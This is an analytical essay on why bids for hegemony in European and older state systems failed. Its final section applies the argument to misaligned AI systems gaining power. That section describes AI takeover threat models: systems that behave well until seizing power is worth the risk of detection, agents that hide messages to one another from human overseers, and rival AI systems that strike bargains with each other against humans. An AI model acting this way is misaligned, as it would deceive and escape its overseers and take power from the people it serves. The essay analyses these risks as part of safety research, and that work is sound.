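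Schmider calls Hitler's declaration of war on the United States completely avoidable. Germany's pact with Japan was defensive, and the attack on Pearl Harbor had already provided the distraction Hitler wanted. He did not even ask the Japanese to blockade Vladivostok, although nearly half of the American cargo for the Soviet Union eventually travelled by the Pacific route. On 29 November his armaments minister, Fritz Todt, had told him he had to negotiate because the enemy was building so many tanks. Hitler answered, probably correctly, that nobody would negotiate with him.

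If Hitler had waited to declare war on the United States, Roosevelt might have struggled to persuade Congress to fight Germany too while the public was angry at Japan. But American and British planners had agreed early in 1941 that Germany would be the more important enemy, and clashes in the Atlantic would have continued. The declaration was a response to American hostility, but it was also a blunder, because it saved Roosevelt a difficult argument and gained Germany little. It probably brought forward a war that was already likely. When Hitler declared war, Soviet troops were already driving the Germans back from Moscow, so it is hard to see how a delay of a few months would have won the war for him.

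### How Louis XIV got out in time

Louis XIV died in bed as the ruler of a larger France than he had inherited. *How Louis XIV Survived His Hegemonic Bid* (2025), which its author summarised in the online magazine Meer, attributes this to concessions he made while still fairly strong, which split the coalitions against him before they could defeat him.

Louis XIV made concessions to end the Nine Years' War of 1688–97. In 1696 he gave up the fortress of Pinerolo, which France had held for more than sixty years, and the duke of Savoy left the Grand Alliance. The next year Louis returned Luxembourg and most of his conquests beyond the Rhine, and recognised William III as king of England, but he kept Strasbourg.

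The War of the Spanish Succession fits less well. Louis was already weak when he made his offer of 1709, and his enemies rejected it. He escaped partly because the Tories, who wanted peace, won the British election of 1710, and partly because the Austrian throne changed hands in 1711. Moderation helped him only once some of his enemies also wanted to stop fighting.

Napoleon had a similar opportunity in November 1813, when the allies suggested that France might keep its "natural frontiers" on the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees. This would have left France larger than it had ever been under Louis. Historians question how sincere the offer was, but Napoleon replied evasively, and by the time he accepted, the allies were no longer offering those terms. Early in 1918, Germany could have offered to give up Belgium, which mattered most to Britain, while keeping its influence in the east, but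 Ludendorff attacked instead. A state that makes such concessions survives by giving up part of what it was fighting for, so Louis's example is better evidence of how to survive a failed bid than of how one could have succeeded.

### What can six failures prove?

If every bid had the same chance of success, *p*, and no bid's result affected another's, the chance that all *n* bids would fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses six bids, and also four and eight because historians disagree about which bids to count.

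| Chance of success per bid | All 4 fail | All 6 fail | All 8 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 53% | 43% |
| 20% | 41% | 26% | 17% |
| 40% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |

If each of the six bids had a one-in-five chance of success, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that all six failed, so their failure can be explained without a law of history.

The same formula gives an upper limit. Statisticians often ask which values of *p* would make the observed result less likely than 5 per cent, and treat those values as too high. For six failures, the limit is the value at which (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05:

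*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = about 0.39

The record is therefore compatible with any chance of success per bid from zero to about 39 per cent. The upper limit would be 53 per cent if we counted four bids and 31 per cent if we counted eight.

If a law made success impossible, all six bids were certain to fail. If each bid instead had a 20 per cent chance of success, the probability of six failures was 26 per cent. Six failures are therefore about four times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two equally probable would now give the law a probability of about 79 per cent, which is well short of proof.

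The bids were not independent either, which weakens the evidence further. The Channel, for example, protected England from Philip II, Napoleon and Hitler. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Europe's geography and alliances ruled out hegemony altogether, and that otherwise each bid had a 40 per cent chance of success. Each bid's overall chance is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all six fail is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.047, or about 52 per cent, twice the earlier figure.

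Earlier bids also influenced later ones. Germany's bid under Hitler followed from its defeat in 1918, but it might never have begun without him. The political scientist John Mueller, whom Goertz and Levy quote, listed several ways Hitler could have died or lost power before 1939. For example, the bullet that killed the man marching next to him in Munich in 1923 could have hit him instead. Mueller thought that in any of those cases the Second World War would most probably not have happened.

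Defenders could also learn from earlier wars, and Dehio believed that each victory left the flanking powers stronger. If he was right, Hitler faced worse odds than Philip II, and a single percentage for the chance of success would not fit both bids.

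## What happens in a system that has no outside powers?

Dehio's flanking powers grew by expanding into the rest of the world, which they could do only while some of it remained outside the European system. By 1945 the two strongest, the United States and the Soviet Union, were the leading members of a state system that covered the globe. No independent powers remained outside this closed system to enter and change the outcome, so if outside help had been the main protection against hegemony, the world no longer had it.

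### How the world became closed

In January 1904 the British geographer Halford Mackinder told the Royal Geographical Society that the age of European expansion, which he dated from Columbus, was over. Explorers had mapped most of the land, and states had claimed nearly all of it. The world would now be a "closed political system", in which a shock in one region would echo back from the far side of the globe instead of dying away in unclaimed territory. Mackinder worried that railways would let Russia, perhaps allied with Germany, develop the Eurasian interior, build a fleet with its resources and dominate the world. He expected sea powers such as Britain, the United States and Japan to resist from around the edge, so even a closed system could contain states that a conquering army would find hard to reach.

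Dehio placed the break later, in 1945, because the United States and the Russian interior still supplied fresh strength against Germany in both world wars. *Ludwig Dehio* quotes a passage in which he described a tendency to unite the shrinking globe, which would continue unless people everywhere gave up the struggle for power at the same time.

In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), the American scholar Hans Morgenthau described the loss of the independent balancer and of the colonial frontier. Britain had often stayed uncommitted until late, so each side had a reason to moderate its aims in the hope of winning British support. After 1945 no state was strong enough to decide the balance between the Americans and the Soviets. European governments had also often settled disputes by trading claims to other people's land, as Britain and France did in 1904 over Egypt and Morocco. Once states had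 divided up the whole world, one great power could gain only if another lost.

The frontier argument is the weaker of the two, since colonies also caused quarrels. Germany challenged France over Morocco in 1905 and again in 1911, and both crises drew Britain and France closer.

### Eight systems outside modern Europe

Most ideas about the balance of power come from Europe, where nobody achieved lasting hegemony. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) studied eight cases from elsewhere, covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency toward balance. In the introduction to a book that includes the same cases, *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) wrote that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They count a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of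 it politically and militarily, even if a few others stay independent.

| System | Outcome | Part played by newcomers or outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Near East, 900–600 BC | Assyria broke several coalitions and eventually took Egypt | The Medes, from the Iranian plateau, helped Babylon destroy Assyria |
| Greek cities, fifth century BC | No city ruled all the others | Persia failed to conquer them, then financed their wars |
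| Greek kingdoms, around 200 BC | A balance between three kingdoms collapsed | Rome came in at the request of weaker states |
| India, 600–232 BC | Magadha conquered its rivals, and its Mauryan kings ruled most of the subcontinent | Alexander the Great reached the north-west in 326 BC, but his army soon turned back |
| China, to 221 BC | Qin conquered all the others | No outsider was strong enough to stop it |
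| The Mediterranean under the Roman Republic | Rome became an empire | Parthia, to the east, resisted Rome but could not reverse its conquests |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 | The Aztecs dominated central Mexico and the Incas the Andes | Spain allied with their enemies and then ruled everyone |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China was usually dominant, and its neighbours seldom combined against it | The Manchus conquered China from the north in the seventeenth century |

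Kaufman and colleagues accept Dehio's point that new members can preserve a balance, and they suggest that an empire may create its own opponents by annexing the states on its border. This puts pressure on tribes further out, giving them a reason to form states of their own. The Medes fit this description fairly well.

But the newcomers in these cases often became conquerors. Within about seventy years of Assyria's fall, the Persians had conquered the Medes and Babylon. The people of Tlaxcala, who had long resisted the Aztecs, joined Hernán Cortés against them in 1519 and became Spanish subjects. Dehio's flanking powers were safer rescuers, because Britain's army was too small to occupy the continent, and Britain and Austria watched Russia closely. An outside power therefore protects a system only if something prevents it from taking over.

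The ability to govern conquered land also varied. Suppose the strongest state has a strength of 3 and faces three neighbours with a strength of 2 each. It conquers one, and the other two combine against it with a strength of 4.

- If it can use three-quarters of the conquered state's strength: 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and it is now stronger than the remaining two together.
- If it can use only a quarter: 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and they can still outmatch it.

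Assyria moved towards the higher figure under King Tiglath-Pileser III (745–727 BC), who replaced many local rulers with governors and enlisted conquered soldiers in his army. Kaufman and colleagues found that geography had less consistent effects. For example, the Aegean helped protect the Greeks from Persia, but the Romans used the Mediterranean as a transport route.

### How much can ancient cases prove?

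The book's conclusion surveys a larger sample, with a less one-sided result. According to Oxford University Press's *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), the editors compared more than forty state systems over 7,500 years and found balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common. They counted by decade, so one long-lived empire adds many unbalanced decades.

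The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni published a critical reply to Wohlforth and colleagues in 2009. *A Regional International System or an International Society of States?* (Aissaoui 2026) associates her with the view that the last few hundred years are enough to understand balance-of-power theory. If that is right, Assyrian or Aztec evidence cannot refute a theory about modern states, which have permanent embassies, fixed borders and a shared idea of balance. But this defence conflicts with Waltz's claim that his theory held for all the centuries we can contemplate, and a theory that applies only to modern Europe cannot tell us much about a global system with different weapons and members.

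Aissaoui argues that balancing is much older than Europe. In the late second millennium BC, the rulers of Egypt, the Hittites, Babylonia and other kingdoms wrote to one another as equals and competed for the loyalty of small buffer states in Syria. Around 1259 BC, Egypt and the Hittites ended a long rivalry with a peace treaty. So the region had several great powers for centuries before Assyria dominated it. This is evidence against limiting balancing to modern Europe and against treating hegemony as the normal result elsewhere.

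The Chinese case needs a similar correction. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* uses two periods of division after Qin's conquest, in the third and sixth centuries AD, as examples of systems with three great powers. Oxford University Press, however, claims that China never again became a contest between several states after that conquest.

In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the balance of power and found strong evidence against treating balance as the natural tendency of international politics. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he wrote that a weaker theory might survive, in which states try to balance but do not necessarily succeed.

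### Persia as paymaster

Persia was the outside power that Greek states could draw on against each other, though it acted for its own benefit. After failing to conquer Greece in 480–479 BC, it lost control of many Greek cities on the Anatolian coast to an alliance led by Athens. From 412 BC it paid Sparta to fight Athens, in return for recognition of its claim to those cities. The historian Thucydides reports that the Athenian exile Alcibiades advised the Persian governor Tissaphernes to let the two sides wear each other out.

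Persian support became more reliable in 407 BC, when the king's son Cyrus arrived on the coast with 500 talents of silver. According to Xenophon, Cyrus raised the rowers' pay from three obols a day to four. A warship carried about 200 men, six obols made a drachma, and 6,000 drachmas made a talent:

- One ship: 200 men × 4 obols × 30 days = 24,000 obols, or 4,000 drachmas a month.
- The Spartan fleet of 90 ships: 90 × 4,000 = 360,000 drachmas, or 60 talents a month.

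Cyrus's silver would therefore have paid the fleet for about eight months. Even a full year's pay, 720 talents, was only about 5 per cent of Persia's annual tribute a century earlier, which Herodotus put at 14,560 talents.

After defeating Athens, Sparta sent armies against Persia in Anatolia. In 395 BC, according to Xenophon, a Persian agent distributed 50 talents among politicians in Thebes, Corinth and Argos, which then went to war with Sparta. These cities already resented Sparta, so the money probably encouraged the war more than it caused it. The next year a Persian fleet, with an Athenian as joint commander, destroyed the Spartan fleet. But Athens recovered and began helping rebels against Persia, and the Persians went back to supporting Sparta. The peace of 386 BC gave Persia the Greek cities of Anatolia and declared most other Greek cities independent.

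Persia prevented any one Greek city from becoming strong enough to threaten it, but only while it watched Greece closely. When Philip II of Macedon rose on Greece's northern edge, Persia sent some help to the city of Perinthus in 340 BC but did not finance a general coalition. Philip defeated Athens and Thebes two years later. By 330 BC his son Alexander had conquered Persia, and the Greek cities could no longer get money from it.

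### Rome and the Greek kingdoms

Alexander's empire broke up after his death. By the middle of the third century BC, three dynasties dominated the eastern Mediterranean: the Antigonids in Macedon, the Seleucids in Syria and further east, and the Ptolemies in Egypt. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that three-power systems are especially warlike, and that when one of the three suddenly weakens, the other two race to prey on it.

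Ptolemy IV died in about 204 BC and left a child as king of Egypt. Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III then reportedly agreed to divide the Ptolemies' possessions. The old balance of power failed and weaker Greek states turned to Rome, according to the blogger ahorbinski's summary of the historian Arthur Eckstein. Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help soon after it had beaten Carthage, the only other great power in the western Mediterranean.

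Rome first behaved much as Dehio's flanking powers did. It defeated Philip in 197 BC, withdrew its troops from Greece in 194 BC and drove Antiochus III out of western Anatolia a few years later. But no other state could now restrain Rome. Its hegemony was clear by 168 BC, when it abolished the Macedonian monarchy and forced the Seleucid king Antiochus IV to end his invasion of Egypt. A Roman envoy demanded that he withdraw, drew a circle round him in the sand and told him to answer before stepping out of it. Antiochus agreed to leave.

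Even Rome's friends lost their freedom of action. When Rhodes tried to mediate between Rome and Macedon, the Romans punished it by making the island of Delos a duty-free port. According to Polybius, Rhodes' harbour revenue fell from a million drachmas to 150,000. By 30 BC Rome had annexed Macedonia, Egypt and what remained of the Seleucid kingdom.

Parthia, which had taken over Iran and Mesopotamia, was still independent. It destroyed a Roman army in 53 BC and overran Syria in 40 BC, but the Romans recovered the province within about two years. So the Mediterranean was never completely closed to outside powers, but Parthia was too weak there to help the states Rome had conquered.

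### Did closure bring hegemony after 1945?

No state has yet dominated the global system as Rome dominated its own. From a European point of view, the Cold War resembled earlier rescues, since the United States sent troops across the Atlantic to Germany to balance the Soviet army. But in the world as a whole there was no outside power to restore the balance, and still no state gained control.

China showed that a power inside the global system could serve as a reserve by changing sides, much as Morgenthau's independent balancer had done. It was a Soviet ally in the 1950s, fought the Soviets on their shared border in 1969 and received President Richard Nixon in 1972. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union kept more than forty divisions near the Chinese frontier.

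The Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States with no military equal. In the mid-2000s it accounted for more than two-fifths of the world's military spending. Duck of Minerva described the apparent lack of balancing against it as part of a general crisis for balance-of-power theory. Voeten (2011), in a symposium on *World Out of Balance*, agreed that there was little evidence that powerful states were trying to overthrow American primacy. This fits the earlier finding that leading sea powers meet fewer hostile coalitions.

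American primacy, however, fell short of hegemony over the world. France and Germany refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite American threats of sanctions. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to a 2023 article, accepts that the United States is still the strongest country but argues that it is not the only great power. In January 2026, Stephen Walt wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Walt 2026) that nobody should be surprised by the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats.

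### What could replace an outside reserve?

Nuclear weapons are probably the most important substitute. In earlier wars, the threatened states had to assemble forces that matched the leader's. A nuclear state can deter a much stronger one if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit of value from conquest and lose 50 from retaliation. It should expect a net loss if the chance of retaliation is more than 2 per cent.

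Charles de Gaulle used similar reasoning to justify France's nuclear force. France could not win a war with the Soviet Union, but it might do more damage than conquering France was worth. If France had had such weapons in 1940, it would have depended much less on Britain and the United States.

Deterrence has limits, though. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and a government may doubt that an ally would risk its own cities to protect someone else's. Deterrence also fails if an attacker can destroy the other side's weapons first or intercept them. And it cannot explain American restraint before August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. Some people at the time argued for preventive war, but the United States had only about fifty bombs in the middle of 1948, and its government did not want to conquer and occupy the Soviet Union.

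Restraint explains that choice better, and it can also make dominance last longer. According to Oxford University Press, Chinese rulers usually did not try to conquer Korea, Vietnam or Japan, and used gifts and ceremonies to make their superiority more acceptable. The United States likewise gave its allies a voice through NATO and other institutions. But restraint protects weaker states less reliably than their own weapons do, because the next ruler may abandon it. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro argued that the United States could keep its military lead only by staying engaged abroad and accommodating its rivals' economic growth, particularly China's. He also argued that this strategy would lead it into frequent wars.

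The difficulty of ruling conquered people limits even a state that no other state can check. Ming China occupied Vietnam in 1407 and gave up after about twenty years of resistance. In 1995 the American analyst James Quinlivan suggested that controlling a hostile population could take 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, occupying a country of 50 million people would take a million soldiers and police. A conqueror can recruit local people, as Britain did in India, but it then depends on their loyalty.

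Nationalism makes such loyalty harder to win. Kaufman and colleagues note that people attached to a local identity resist foreign rule more fiercely, and that the norm of national self-determination helped end Europe's colonial empires. France had more than 400,000 troops in Algeria in the late 1950s and still left in 1962. But nationalism does more to end occupations than to prevent hegemony. A dominant state may leave other governments in place and control only their foreign policy, as the Soviet Union largely did in Finland after 1945.

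### Could the world unite without a conqueror?

Some scholars expect closure to lead to neither a balance nor an empire. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that states need a common authority when they can easily destroy one another. Distance once protected them, but nuclear missiles have brought the whole world within range. He thought a world empire would be dangerous in a different way, so he favoured agreements by which states restrain each other, especially on nuclear weapons. He called this "co-binding". Kaufman and colleagues add that members of such a confederation would still be tempted to leave the effort to others.

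Alexander Wendt went further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), predicting a world state within perhaps 100 to 200 years. He defined it as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, which could leave national governments with many of their powers. He expected it to form because increasingly destructive weapons make war between states too damaging, and because people and states want others to recognise them as equals. Wendt thought an empire that denied its subjects this recognition would provoke revolts, so only a world state that granted it could be stable.

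The argument about recognition helps explain why colonial empires fell, but it does not show that a world state is inevitable. States can recognise each other as equals and still keep separate armies, and nuclear deterrence may make them feel safe enough to do so. If the government of a world state became oppressive, its people would also have no foreign refuge, and no rival state could oppose it.

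### Does closure make hegemony likelier?

Japan is an unusually clear example of a nearly closed system. After 1467 it was divided among warlords who ruled their domains much like independent states, and for about a century none of them dominated the others. Between 1568 and 1590, Oda Nobunaga and his successor Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified the country, and no foreign power intervened to stop them. The outside world still mattered a little, because Japanese gunsmiths had been copying Portuguese firearms since the 1540s. In Renaissance Italy no state conquered the rest, but Italy was largely free of outside interference for only forty years, from 1454 to 1494, less than half as long as Japan remained divided.

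The effect of closure is easier to see in a simple formula:

chance of lasting hegemony = chance of defeating the other members × (1 − chance that outsiders reverse the result)

If a state bidding for hegemony has a 40 per cent chance of defeating the other members of the system, and outside powers would reverse its victory half the time, its chance of lasting hegemony is 20 per cent. Without outside powers, that chance rises to 40 per cent. But if nuclear weapons and nationalism cut the chance of victory to 10 per cent, lasting hegemony is less likely than it was when outside powers could intervene.

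Hegemony is therefore more likely in a system with no outside powers, other things being equal, but much else changed after 1945. Nuclear weapons appeared at almost the same time as the world ran out of outside powers to draw on, so we cannot tell from the period since then how a closed system would behave without nuclear weapons.

The absence of outside powers also affects how long hegemony might last. The Medes helped to end Assyrian rule from outside, but rulers without strong foreign enemies can still lose power, as the Qin dynasty did when revolts brought it down about fifteen years after it unified China. In a closed system, the main threats to a hegemon would be revolts and splits within the government, so it would have a strong reason to disarm its subjects and watch its officials closely.

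## Would a world dominated by AI systems have an outside reserve of power?

An AI system that ran factories, weapons and surveillance through software would need far fewer officials and soldiers than a human hegemon, so revolts and splits would threaten it less. Stopping it would depend even more on power it did not yet control.

The danger comes from misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that capable systems that can plan would often have reason to seek power, because power is useful for many aims. He estimated the chance of a resulting catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent a year later.

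Carlsmith thought people might lose control of events to several misaligned systems of similar ability, competing and cooperating with one another, and not only to a single system. He compared people in that situation to chimpanzees, which have little power over their own future even though no single person rules the world. One AI system might also overtake the others, much as one state did in each of the European bids. The comparison with Dehio's Europe is this report's, not Carlsmith's.

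Restoring the balance of power in Europe usually preserved the independence of at least the larger states, but a balance among misaligned AI systems might leave people with no independence. A useful outside reserve would therefore have to stop any one system from dominating and also leave people able to run their own affairs.

### Five conditions for a useful reserve

The European cases suggest five conditions:

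1. **Safety from early defeat.** The strongest army on the continent could not reach Britain, but Philip II took Portugal in 1580 and gained its empire.
2. **Resources outside the contest.** Germany could not seize American factories. American silver, by contrast, already belonged to the Habsburgs.
3. **A motive to prevent hegemony.** In 1939 Stalin had the means to resist Hitler but made a pact with him.
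4. **Arrival in time.** American soldiers helped to win in 1918 because the British and French had held out that spring.
5. **Enough strength to matter.** Parthia overran Roman Syria in 40 BC but soon lost it again.

A reserve has to meet all five conditions. If it had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The table applies the conditions to six candidates as they stood in late 2026.

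| Candidate | Safe from early defeat? | Resources outside the contest? | Motive? | In time? | Strong enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and forces that do not depend on AI | Partly; hard to hack, but open to physical attack | Yes, though fewer as AI spreads | Yes, once they see the danger | Yes, if already organised | Probably now, less clearly later |
| AI systems still under human control | Doubtful; rivals might subvert them | Few; they use the same kinds of chips and power supplies | Only while control holds | Yes | Yes, if close to the leader |
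| Countries and open-weight models behind the leaders | Copies of models are; data centres are not | Some | Countries usually; models depend on who runs them | Perhaps, at a lag of months | Only with enough chips |
| Nuclear arsenals | Partly; submarines are hard to find | Yes | Yes, for their governments | Yes | Enough to destroy, not to govern |
| Uncommitted chips, energy and factories | No | Yes, until someone takes them | Depends on the owner | Months or years | Potentially very strong |
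| Space | Partly | Hardly any yet | Depends on the owner | No | No |

None of the six clearly meets every condition. Forces that do not depend on AI come closest at present. A hacker cannot take over a rifle or a paper map, and Carlsmith noted that the world's infrastructure is built mainly for people to use. But armies also need fuel, electricity and communications, and the more of these a force hands to software, the less it can serve as an outside reserve.

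AI systems under human control could be the strongest defenders, and Carlsmith expected people to use them to detect and resist misaligned ones. But it is hard to know whether a system really is under control. He warned that a misaligned system might behave well for a long time after release because seizing power was not yet worth the risk of detection. The risk could become worth taking once other misaligned systems had thrown society into disorder. Such a reserve might therefore fail just when people needed it, as Napoleon's Saxon troops did when they changed sides at Leipzig.

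Uncommitted chips and factories resemble the idle American plants of 1940, except that the United States had a government to organise them. Without an owner able to defend them, whichever side reaches them first could take them. In the longer term, the same problem applies to space. If the leading AI system were the first to mine or build there, the new resources would strengthen its bid for hegemony, as silver from the Americas strengthened the Habsburgs.

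### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer the best current evidence on how closely others follow the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that led the open-weight group, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Raschka added that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

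Most other measures give a longer gap than three months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that larger gap in hacking and related skills, which would matter more in a struggle between AI systems. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

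A model three months behind the leader doesn't guarantee outside help within three months. Downloaded copies are almost impossible to destroy, which protects them well against early defeat, but they can't run without chips and electricity. Opposing sides can also use the same model. A government could run one copy to defend a power grid while a criminal used another to attack it.

The lag may also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since revenue pays for further investment. A reserve that relies on companies giving away expensive models could shrink for purely commercial reasons.

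### What differs from Europe

Distance protects software much less than it protected Russia. Napoleon's horses ate more of their load with each day's march, but copying a program to another continent takes almost no resources. An attacker could subvert a distant data centre without moving any troops, but would still need physical force to hold the building against people willing to cut the power.

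Subversion could also reach the members of a coalition. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues warned in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that AI agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe group. Agents might hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text, and a person who read all of it might still miss them. Defenders who relied on several AI systems to check one another would have to allow for hidden messages between those systems.

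A lead can also come from growth without conquest. Louis XIV alarmed his neighbours by visibly seizing fortresses. A company whose AI systems help to design better ones takes nothing from anyone, so its rivals have no obvious moment to form a coalition. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined such a process at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore learn that a lead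 is growing without being able to judge how fast.

Faster growth makes the same lead in time worth more. If a capability doubles at a steady rate and the follower stays a fixed time behind:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

For a lag of three months, the leader's advantage is:

- 1.2 times if the capability doubles every 12 months.
- 1.8 times if it doubles every 3.6 months.
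- 8 times if it doubles every month.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the length of software tasks that models can complete. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, which implies that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also found that the task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If that continued, the gap would close.

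In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson argued that once AI can replace human labour, economic growth might speed up as an economy gets larger. A country with an early lead could then come to produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone. This depends on growth continuing to accelerate. If shortages of land, energy or materials slowed the leader first, other countries could catch up.

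Rival AI systems might also strike a bargain instead of fighting. Suppose two of them contest resources worth 100, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20 of the 100:

- Stronger system's expected result from war: 0.6 × 80 = 48.
- Weaker system's expected result from war: 0.4 × 80 = 32.

Any agreement that gave the stronger system between 48 and 68 would leave both better off than war. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that human states also have such bargains available, but may miss them because each side hides its strength or cannot trust the other to keep a promise. AI systems might be better at inspecting each other and making promises binding, and Carlsmith thought that even systems with fairly different aims might work together against people. If they did, humanity would be in the position of Poland in August 1939, when Germany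 and the Soviet Union agreed to divide it.

But rapid growth makes such bargains less stable. A system that expects to be eight times stronger next year has little reason to keep this year's terms. Its weaker partner knows this and would have reason to seek allies early, possibly including people, so Dehio's mechanism is more likely to work.

### The case that a reserve would survive

Physical bottlenecks are one reason to expect that a reserve would survive. Carlsmith noted that chip factories cost billions of dollars, that some research needs laboratories and physical experiments, and that a system trying to improve itself may need a lot of computing power. Wu (2022), in a student dissertation titled *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, used the example of the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb did not explode until 1945,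 and the United States still did not gain control of the world. Wu argued more generally that rivals need only enough power to block a would-be hegemon, which usually takes less time to build than the power to dominate.

This is a good argument against a takeover within days by a system that has only software. It is weaker against a leader that already runs much of the economy, because shortages of chips and electricity slow the followers too. Such bottlenecks protect the outside reserve only if the leader does not control them.

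Nuclear deterrence is harder to apply to AI systems than it was to states. Carlsmith pointed out that an AI system may lack the "return address" that a threat of retaliation requires. It might also keep copies of itself elsewhere. If those copies reduced the attacker's loss in the earlier example from 50 units to half a unit, it would lose less than the 1 unit it gained from conquest, even if retaliation were certain.

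An AI system with copies everywhere would still need working chips, power stations and, for now, people to maintain them. A nuclear war would destroy much of this. Deterrence could therefore work against a system that valued its long-term survival and could not yet rebuild industry by itself, provided somebody could make the threat credible. It would also work, much as before, against a government that used AI to seek hegemony.

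The third reason for optimism is that there are many developers. Wu argued that AI systems with different aims could obstruct one another, and that one might even stop another from exterminating humanity, to keep that rival from becoming too powerful. How much protection this offers depends largely on whether the systems fail independently. If five systems each had an independent 30 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that all five were misaligned would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If there were also a 20 per cent chance that a flaw in their shared training methods had misaligned all of them, the chance that all five were misaligned would be at least 20 per cent. Developers use many of the same methods and often the same chips, so there are fewer independent defenders than companies.

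### Ten doublings in three years

Carlsmith thought that fast progress would leave less time to learn from failures and correct them. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, gives a rough idea of the speed. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave new estimates in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

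The United States took roughly three years to mobilise for the Second World War. If AI systems' time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in three years, growing 1,024-fold. A time horizon of 40 hours would become one of about 41,000 hours, roughly twenty years of one person's work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in three years | Increase in time horizon |
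|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 5.5 months | Mozilla's fit for closed models | 6.5 | About 90 times |
| 7 months | Slow end of METR's earlier long-run estimate | 5.1 | About 35 times |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better established than any single model's score, though it may not last three more years.

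A thousandfold longer time horizon would not mean a thousandfold increase in power. One of the measure's designers described its limits in a note for METR (2026). A time horizon does not show how long a model can work unsupervised, and some jobs need a success rate of at least 98 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent the measure uses. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer tasks than in software. METR's tasks were also self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration.

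Equal proportional increases in task length also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from inside Google. Faisal also reports that the models still fell short of people on work that required judgement.

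Power in a struggle for hegemony also includes chips, energy, weapons and people willing to obey. None of these grows automatically as AI systems become able to complete longer tasks. A model that could plan a twenty-year project would still have to wait for things to be built. But a reserve that took three years to organise would face an opponent whose abilities nobody could predict at the start. Some part of the reserve would have to be ready beforehand, unless others were already holding that opponent back, as Britain and the Soviet Union held back Germany.

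### Could the rescuer become the next master?

Dehio observed that the flanking powers enlarged their empires each time they rescued Europe from a would-be hegemon. An AI system that defeated a rival could gain more, and faster, because it could run its own software on the captured chips almost immediately. Assyria and Rome needed governors, garrisons and time to draw strength from the states they conquered.

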